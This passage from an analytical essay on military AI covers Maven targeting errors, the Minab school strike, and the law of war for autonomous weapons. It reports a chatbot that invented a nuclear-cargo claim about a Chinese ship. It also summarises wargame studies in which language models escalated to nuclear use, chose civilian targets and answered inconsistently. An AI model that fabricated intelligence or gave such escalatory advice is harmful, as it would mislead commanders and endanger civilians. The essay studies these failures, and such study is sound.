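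The best-known accuracy figures cover only Maven's computer vision. Military Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so the current version is probably more accurate. The figures also don't include how often the software marks something that isn't there, which is needed to work out what share of its detections are right.

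In a 2021 Air Force trial, an experimental targeting program reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers but was right only about 25 per cent of the time in realistic conditions. The officer in the valley who needed a probability above 0.8 would have fired based on that score and been wrong about three times in four. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the trial, blamed the training data.

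Detecting an object correctly can still lead to a wrongful death. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. If Shabibi is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

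Shabibi's article for the monitoring group Airwars also examines Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. He finds that civilian harm increased afterwards and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it. These findings challenge the assumption that more software means fewer civilian deaths. They are weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the military keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted.

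### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Parents were on their way to take their children home. The American record of the building had the right location but was wrong about what the building was.

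Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April, and Amnesty International arrived at the same number. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down the prosecutor's toll as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) notes that Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on the published lists with details on body bags and caskets, which supports the lists but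 does not confirm the total. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed and probably the best available, though it too comes from a government at war.

Public sources show that the school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and that the Corps's navy still used the buildings next door. Satellite images show a fence separating the school from the base by 2016. The New York Times found that the watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*.

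Verified video shows a Tomahawk striking the base beside the school, and the United States was the only country in the war to use that missile. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

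Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from people who spoke anonymously about an internal Pentagon investigation. They told Bloomberg that the military had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier and never corrected the entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded the change in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. The Decoder reports that its replacement is years behind schedule.

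NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports, citing The New York Times, that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But a commercial image from 2018 already shows the painted walls and the football pitch. The staff may have had an older or poorer picture, or may not have recognised what they saw.

Shortly before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officers had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, and intelligence staff first updated information on mobile launchers and the most threatening sites. Fixed sites such as the one in Minab were a lower priority. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Planners entered the site into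 Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

Three sources told CNN that commanders set aside warnings about old intelligence to move quickly, Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. The US military's target-development platform marked old records as needing a new check, and a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

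The command's civilian-harm team, by then down to one person, did not review the site. Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory, and Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether it would have caught the mistake. In 2022 the Pentagon had launched a programme that included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

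The officials said some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, without being able to explain why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of tools like Maven often come to rely on them for things the contract doesn't promise.

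Some accounts conflict. In March, one person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had listed the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officers had confused the two. The Pentagon's report could resolve this, but as of October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

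CNN's sources also said that commanders never ordered the usual in-depth review of all the intelligence on the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* also reports a different explanation from an American official, who said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review because several agencies that would have taken part had a role in the strike.

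### Human error, misplaced trust or a missing check

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and that people had made an ordinary wartime mistake. In 1999, a closely similar mistake, made without machine learning, led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were stretched thin.

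The explanation fits the most specific evidence from Minab: an uncorrected entry, a note in the wrong system and alerts that commanders set aside. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But the officials stated their conclusion in March, before investigators had finished, and later accounts of the same inquiry list reliance on AI among the causes.

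The main evidence for blaming misplaced trust is that some staff thought Maven would notice old data. If they checked less carefully for that reason, the software contributed to the deaths even though it did exactly what its makers intended. Experiments have found this kind of automation bias in other settings, but no public evidence shows that anyone skipped a check because of Maven. The ignored alerts also complicate this explanation, because a commander who overrides a warning that a record is old can't have been counting on software to supply one. Misplaced trust and haste may both have played a part, with analysts expecting too much of Maven and their superiors in too much of a hurry to wait.

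Maven could also have contributed without anyone trusting it too much. The government chose the pace of the strikes, but software that produces a list in minutes lets a government demand 1,000 targets at once. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the former State Department official Steven Feldstein, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed.

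A third view is that the military needed more AI. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps. This argument is persuasive for Minab, because the school had a website and its playground was visible in satellite images.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are misclassified, and a checking program catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the other 980. It would catch 18 errors, miss two, and flag 49 correct records. Only 27 per cent of its alerts would be right, but an unnecessary check takes little effort, as does sending the drone lower for another look. Checking all 67 alerts at half an hour each would take about 34 hours of work, which five people could do in a day.

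Such an automatic check might not have stopped the strike at Minab, because commanders who had already set aside a warning about the record's age could have set aside another. But a specific alert that the building appeared to be a school would have been harder to ignore than a date stamp that hundreds of other records also carried. The public evidence most strongly supports an organisational failure. Old records were a known problem, which the people in charge accepted in order to attack quickly. Overconfidence in Maven plausibly contributed. An automatic check might help prevent similar errors, but its absence does not explain this one well, because a person with a web browser could have done the same job.

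### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, says the software now helps analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian, besides rechecking the intelligence behind a target. The command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Straight Arrow News reports that the command has refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts.

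These changes address the fault at Minab fairly directly, but there is much less evidence that they work. A person familiar with the upgrades told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many errors they missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect old intelligence to cause deadly mistakes. The Straits Times mentions a series of further incidents with civilian casualties in the months after the strike, but without knowing the causes, it is hard to judge the new checks by them.

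A direct test would give the system a few hundred records of sites whose use is already known, including former barracks that are now clinics or schools, mixed with correct records. The analysts should not be told which records are wrong. The test would measure the share of wrong records caught and the share of correct ones flagged. Testing only on cases like Minab would be too easy, because that school had a website and painted walls. A small clinic in a former barracks, with no outside sign or online presence, would be more informative. The testers should also try a simple rule that forbids striking any fixed site without a recent image.

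Central Command would then need to count how often officers override an alert and record what each site turns out to be. By a standard statistical rule, if investigators examine *n* strikes and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*. For 300 strikes, that is 1 per cent. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, so an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant about 130 wrong targets.

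Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to see the results. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues for a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public account after serious civilian harm. A pause during a war could also lead to deaths, but an audit need not stop the fighting. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both houses of Congress would press the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. Lawmakers could then at least compare the new checks with the failures investigators found.

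Errors in the database are a separate problem because Maven can flag a suspicious record but cannot correct it in the military's official files. If an analyst removes a school from a target list but nobody changes the underlying record, the school can reappear as a naval facility the next time a commander asks for one.

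## Can language models be trusted with intelligence and crisis advice?

In Minab, the software passed on an error that had been in a database for years. A language model can also produce an error that appears in none of its sources. This seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

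### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the answer mixed public information with secret intercepts. Analysts normally try to keep such sources apart, because a manifest records what a shipper declared, while an intercept may record only what somebody said on the phone. Once the chatbot had merged them, a reader could no longer easily tell which source supported the claim, or whether any did.

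Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got the intercepts. Ynetnews writes that the system drew on intercepts stored in government databases. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed them to the chatbot. An analyst who had supplied the intercepts could have compared the answer with them, but one whose software fetched them may never have read them.

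When the analyst used AI again to produce a standard report, the familiar format apparently made the finding look like conventional intelligence, as Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Readers tend to assume that somebody has weighed the sources in such a report. Only the analyst knew how the claim had come about, and the report circulated without that information. An officer who heard the claim from two colleagues might have counted that as confirmation. Officials found the mistake only by going back to the underlying intelligence.

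One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report had passed, and that the analyst may not have known the chatbot was wrong. The ship continued its voyage, and the claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer guess.

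People have made almost the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. Inspectors who searched the ship in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. The 2026 incident therefore doesn't show that chatbots are less reliable than analysts. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and the incident shows how little work it now takes to turn a question into a finished report.

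The incident also doesn't show how often this happens. One source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no count. Even a low error rate could produce many errors, because more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, sending tens of millions of prompts. With 30 million prompts, a serious error in one answer per thousand would mean 30,000 serious errors. Most would involve low-risk tasks such as travel forms. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it.

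Maritime Executive suggests that older and cheaper chatbots invent facts more often than the best current models. It may matter less than it seems whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, described the government's tools as mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick".

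### The wargames of 2024

A language model can make factual errors, such as misreading a manifest. Commanders may also ask it what to do, and researchers have studied this kind of advice mainly by having models play leaders in invented crises.

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 simulated days. Some games began peacefully, and others began after an invasion or a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. One of the five models was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so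 its behaviour is weak evidence of how the products people use would behave.

Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were more aggressive in some of their choices, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also wrote implausibly harmonious discussions between their simulated players. Describing those players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which is a serious flaw in software meant to predict how an opponent will behave.

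Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so the rates of escalation are now mostly of historical interest.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

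At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of each model's appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

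The last row is affected by a rule meant to imitate the confusion of war. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and told only that model that this was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen something less extreme and the rule had replaced its choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of one game.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a time limit. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models also rose from zero to three-quarters. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, even with so few games. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from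 the effect of other details in those scenarios.

Most of the other comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of the games against itself. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 35 to 87 per cent for GPT-5.2's 64 per cent, and about 57 to 98 per cent for Claude's 86 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the games can't establish which of the two models is more likely to use nuclear weapons.

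The rules also favoured aggression. The side that chose the more violent action in a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. This may partly explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage.

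Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same descriptions, so the instructions cannot have determined everything. This is a good answer to the charge that the models merely followed a script, but it does not show that they would have been as warlike in a game where both sides could gain by backing down.

### Which targets do models choose?

A commander is more likely to ask a model for a list of targets than for advice on nuclear war. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, for example, aims to use language models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in simulated games. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions to see what ordinary commercial models would attack. Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets and scored the civilian casualties their attacks could be expected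 to cause.

All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a single-question test would have missed much of the problem. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

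The gap between Llama and Gemini supports this conclusion, since both played under the same rules. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because they depend on the menu of actions Drinkall wrote, and he does not claim that they predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. An armed force could adapt a model to refuse protected targets, for instance, but it would then have to test whether the model still refused them late in a long crisis. All three models are also old now.

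### The same question, five times

The largest test so far, a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, covers more recent models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for it, about half on how far to escalate in a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scale AI sells planning software to the Pentagon and so has an interest in the subject, but the team has released its prompts and answers for others to check.

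In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these choices were threats. GLM, for example, made nuclear threats in 22 per cent of its answers. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. These figures are much lower than those from Payne's games. Unlike the games, the benchmark asks for one decision at a time and has no winner, which suggests that a test's format strongly affects how dangerous a model looks.

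The more troubling result for anyone seeking advice is that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Suppose every model had a favourite answer to each prompt and gave it 85 per cent of the time. All five answers would then agree on about

0.85⁵ ≈ 44 per cent of prompts,

which is close to the real figure. But at least four of the five would agree on about 84 per cent of prompts, and the real figure is 67. The instability must therefore be uneven. On some prompts the answer hardly varies, while on others it is closer to a toss-up, or else some models are much less steady than others. An officer who asks once can't tell which kind of answer has come back.

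Part of the variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that adds randomness to the answers. An army could turn that randomness down to get more consistent advice, but this would hide how close the model was to giving a different answer and would not improve the advice.

Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that rewording a prompt could also change a model's decisions. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, although the language is irrelevant to the decision. In their own test, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models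 choose nuclear options more often. That could be reasonable, since a threat to survival is relevant to the decision.

### Does play predict advice?

The absence of real consequences probably can't explain all of the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons in these games. Human players face no real consequences either, yet the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But those officials played under different rules from Payne's models, and some may have behaved as they thought their colleagues expected.

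The comparison also depends on who the human players are. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could save 20,000 American soldiers. More than half approved. A model that recommended the strike would look reckless compared with Pauly's officials but fairly ordinary compared with the American public. Matching human choices would also not be enough if those choices are bad.

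Advising a commander also differs from playing a game. Payne's models had to commit to one action and could win, whereas a staff officer would probably ask a model for several options, reject some and rewrite others. This review could make a model safer than it appears in a game, or the model's advice could make a reluctant commander more aggressive. To find out, researchers could give the same crisis to several hundred officers, show half a model's recommendation, and compare what the two groups decide. They could also give some officers deliberately bad recommendations and count how many reject them.

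Games can still disprove a vendor's claim that its model will never recommend an attack on a civilian target, since one such recommendation is enough to refute it. A thousand games without one are weaker evidence for the claim, because an actual crisis will contain details that the games' designers did not think of.

### What Petrov knew

Nuclear warning is the hardest case for machine advice. There are only minutes to decide, nobody has data from a real attack, and a mistake could kill millions. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring data from early-warning satellites in a bunker near Moscow. The warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the alarm as highly reliable. Petrov correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

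Petrov knew things that the engineers had not built into the system. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because attacking with five would leave most of the Soviet arsenal intact and invite massive retaliation. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although they would not have detected real missiles until a few minutes later.

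A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 100 but never missed a real attack. After an alarm, the probability of an attack would be about

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1 per cent.

If only 1 real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five missiles divides the odds of an attack by 25, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,500. Petrov didn't do this calculation, and later put his confidence at roughly 50-50.

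Engineers could have written a rule about the number of missiles, if they had thought of it, or made the system wait for radar. American officers in effect did the latter in November 1979, when a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a huge Soviet attack. They checked other sensors, which showed nothing. Software is good at comparing independent sensors. Recognising a kind of failure nobody has foreseen is harder to automate, and this is the best argument for having someone like Petrov in the bunker.

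One success is weak evidence that people make good decisions about nuclear alarms. Petrov doubted that his colleagues, who were career soldiers trained to follow orders, would have done the same. The political context that helps a person interpret an alarm could also have misled him. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a more fearful officer might have seen the alarm as the American response. Political context also helped persuade the crew of the Vincennes that an airliner was a fighter.

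The outcome also affects which stories people can tell. Payne notes that everyone who studies the long record of nuclear restraint lives in a world where past crises ended without nuclear war. Dismissing false alarms is also only half of a warning officer's job. An officer who ignored every alarm would have done as well as Petrov in 1983, but would miss every real attack. Judging whether people do this job well would take many realistic tests that included both simulated attacks and false alarms, without telling the officers which was which.

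Unlike the Soviet satellite system, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about nuclear strategy. It could well flag that five missiles make an unlikely first strike, so this kind of context no longer has to come from a person. But Petrov's story is so well known that a model may simply recognise it, so a good answer to a copy of his problem would show little about how the model would respond to an unfamiliar failure.

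Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of these decisions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in 2024. A model could still influence the decision by summarising the warning data. A summary that gave a president the number of missiles and the system's confidence, but not the fact that the satellites were new, would omit one of the facts that helped Petrov most.

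### Options and objections

A model's instability matters much less when it is used to suggest ideas. Five different answers from five runs are a problem for an officer who wants a single recommendation, but they give an officer looking for what the staff have overlooked more to work with. In an interview published by Fortune (2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared generative AI to a crazy, drunk friend and insisted that "the human analyst has primacy". Even an unreliable source can help with brainstorming, but staff should probably write their own list of options first, because a fluent list from a model can stop people from looking for what is missing.

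Language models may be even more useful for challenging plans. A junior officer may not want to risk their career by telling a general that an operation depends on a doubtful assumption, but a model can be asked to raise such objections without that risk. Someone could have given a model the report on the Chinese ship and asked it to argue that the cargo was innocent, or to list the document supporting each claim. A foolish objection would have wasted perhaps an hour of the staff's time, which is minor compared with sending armed men onto a Chinese ship because of a false claim, as nearly happened.

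Staff usually had time for such a check in cases like this one. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots takes a day to cover 360 nautical miles, so reading the manifest before launching aircraft would rarely let the ship escape. The check has to include the original document, because a second model that sees only the finished report may find it convincing. A person who can judge the answer must also take part. Intelligence veterans told CNN that younger analysts used to these tools may be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny, a form of automation bias.

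A model can also fail as a critic. The discussions that Lamparth's models generated were too agreeable, so a model may need explicit instructions to disagree, and may then produce objections that sound forceful but miss the weakest part of the plan. Answering those objections could make officers more confident in the plan. A headquarters can test for this in an exercise by planting false claims in intelligence reports and giving a model to only some of its teams. It can then count how many false claims each team finds and how many true claims it rejects.

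Payne suggests a larger role for models, which could play thousands of simulated crises to help planners look for dangerous combinations of moves. This would be impractical with human players. He adds that researchers must first learn where the models reason like people and where they do not. That is feasible for an ordinary border dispute, where there are many past cases and plenty of officers to compare with, but much harder for nuclear war. Even so, planners can use a simulated crisis without trusting its forecast. If it shows that their plan gives the other side only ten minutes to distinguish an exercise from an attack, they can check the timing themselves and change the plan.

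## Can an algorithm apply the law of war, and who answers for its errors?

An attack can't be undone, so the law of war requires attackers to establish certain things before a weapon hits. Software may learn to recognise some of them, but others depend on what the attack is for, or on what has changed since someone ordered it.

### Surrender, wounds and direct participation

Distinction is easiest to apply to equipment. Lawyers call missiles, radars and warships military objectives "by nature" because they are military however they are being used. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against such objects, generally where there are no civilians.

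People are harder to classify, because their legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers are lawful targets even when asleep or retreating. They stop being lawful targets once they have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. A machine would have to tell a wounded soldier from one who is lying still to avoid notice. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising wounded and surrendering soldiers.

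People also sometimes fail to honor a surrender. Military logs released by WikiLeaks describe an American helicopter crew in Iraq in 2007 who reported that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. A program that always held fire when people raised their hands might have spared them.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, driving ammunition to fighters at the front counts as direct participation, but making it in a factory does not. A camera might show a man loading the same boxes onto the same truck in both cases, so the software would also need data on where the truck was going. Lawyers dispute parts of the guidance, so even the correct label for a training image may be uncertain.

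An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013), who then headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, explains that doubt forbids an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. He thinks software could calculate the likelihood that a person is a lawful target, lowering the figure if the person appeared to be a child and raising it if the person fired a weapon. He considers it harder to choose how much doubt should make the machine hold fire, because more doubt is tolerable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. He wants people to set that threshold.

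Schmitt was answering Human Rights Watch, which had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He argues that even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians can be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, if it cannot leave the area. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise accuses critics of defining autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstanding what the law requires. Schmitt's desert example is a good answer to the claim that all such weapons are illegal, but it does little to show that a drone hunting people in a town would be lawful. He accepts that a weapon designed for cities must be able to tell fighters from civilians.

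### The same five deaths on two different days

Suppose an enemy command post occupies the basement of an office building, and software estimates that bombing it would kill five civilians. On day 3 of the war, the post is directing a counterattack that could retake a city. By day 60, the enemy army is in disarray and the post has lost contact with most of its units. The estimate is still five deaths, but the strike would now achieve much less. A commander could reasonably order it on day 3 and reject it as disproportionate on day 60. Schmitt uses a similar example to show that military advantage depends on context.

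The estimate of five deaths is a prediction of the kind American staff already make by combining the weapon's precision and blast with the building's structure and the probability that people are inside. Because this method relies heavily on algorithms, Schmitt expects autonomous weapons to make such estimates about as reliably. The result determines how senior the approving officer must be, but not whether the strike is lawful.

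Military advantage is harder to predict, but suppose a future model could forecast that destroying the post on day 3 would delay the counterattack by twelve hours. Someone would still have to decide whether five civilian deaths are excessive for that delay, because the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given delay can justify. A war crimes tribunal would ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Because the test applies to what the commander knew beforehand, a strike reasonably expected to kill five civilians would not be disproportionate just because it killed fifteen.

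This standard leaves commanders a lot of room for judgment. In 2020 Daniel Statman and colleagues reported that military officers and academic experts disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths would be proportionate in the same hypothetical strikes. A model trained on past decisions would be more consistent, but if it were too permissive, it would make the same mistake in every strike.

### Can a commander decide in advance?

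The ICRC holds that the law of war addresses people, and its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* states that the humans using a weapon must comply with the law, however sophisticated the weapon is. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued similarly on the Völkerrechtsblog that the "reasonable commander" standard applies to a human's decision to deploy an autonomous weapon, not to the machine.

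Schmitt accepts that people remain responsible, and concludes that the machine may not need to judge proportionality. A commander could decide beforehand how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a tank, and program that number as an upper limit. The software could raise the limit for a group of tanks, which poses a greater threat than one, or lower it for a tank driving away from the front. Because the machine would miss much of the context, Schmitt says the basic limit would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to change it as the war developed.

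*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, a 2023 article, develops this into a "price tag" approach, which sets an acceptable level of civilian harm for each type of military equipment. It also suggests keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, or using them only in strikes that a commander has already judged. It argues that together these methods would let the weapons do most of the important work in a conventional war. That seems plausible for tank battles and naval warfare, but less so for a war against fighters who live among civilians.

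A limit can also become out of date. If a commander permits up to six civilian deaths for a command post on day 3 and nobody changes the setting, the software will still apply that limit on day 60. An expiry date would help by forcing someone to decide again. A limit on each strike does not limit the total. If the software may accept two civilian deaths per tank and attacks 200 tanks, it could kill 400 civilians without exceeding its instructions.

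Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that, early in the Gaza war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. The Israeli military says it assesses every target individually. If the officers are right, humans made the judgement in advance, as Schmitt proposes, but set a limit that was very far from conservative. Proportionality also requires asking what killing a particular militant would achieve, and a preset limit makes it easy to stop asking.

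### Who can call off the attack?

Schmitt argues that, under the rule of precaution, an army may not send an autonomous weapon alone if it can spare another drone to fly over the area first and make identification more reliable.

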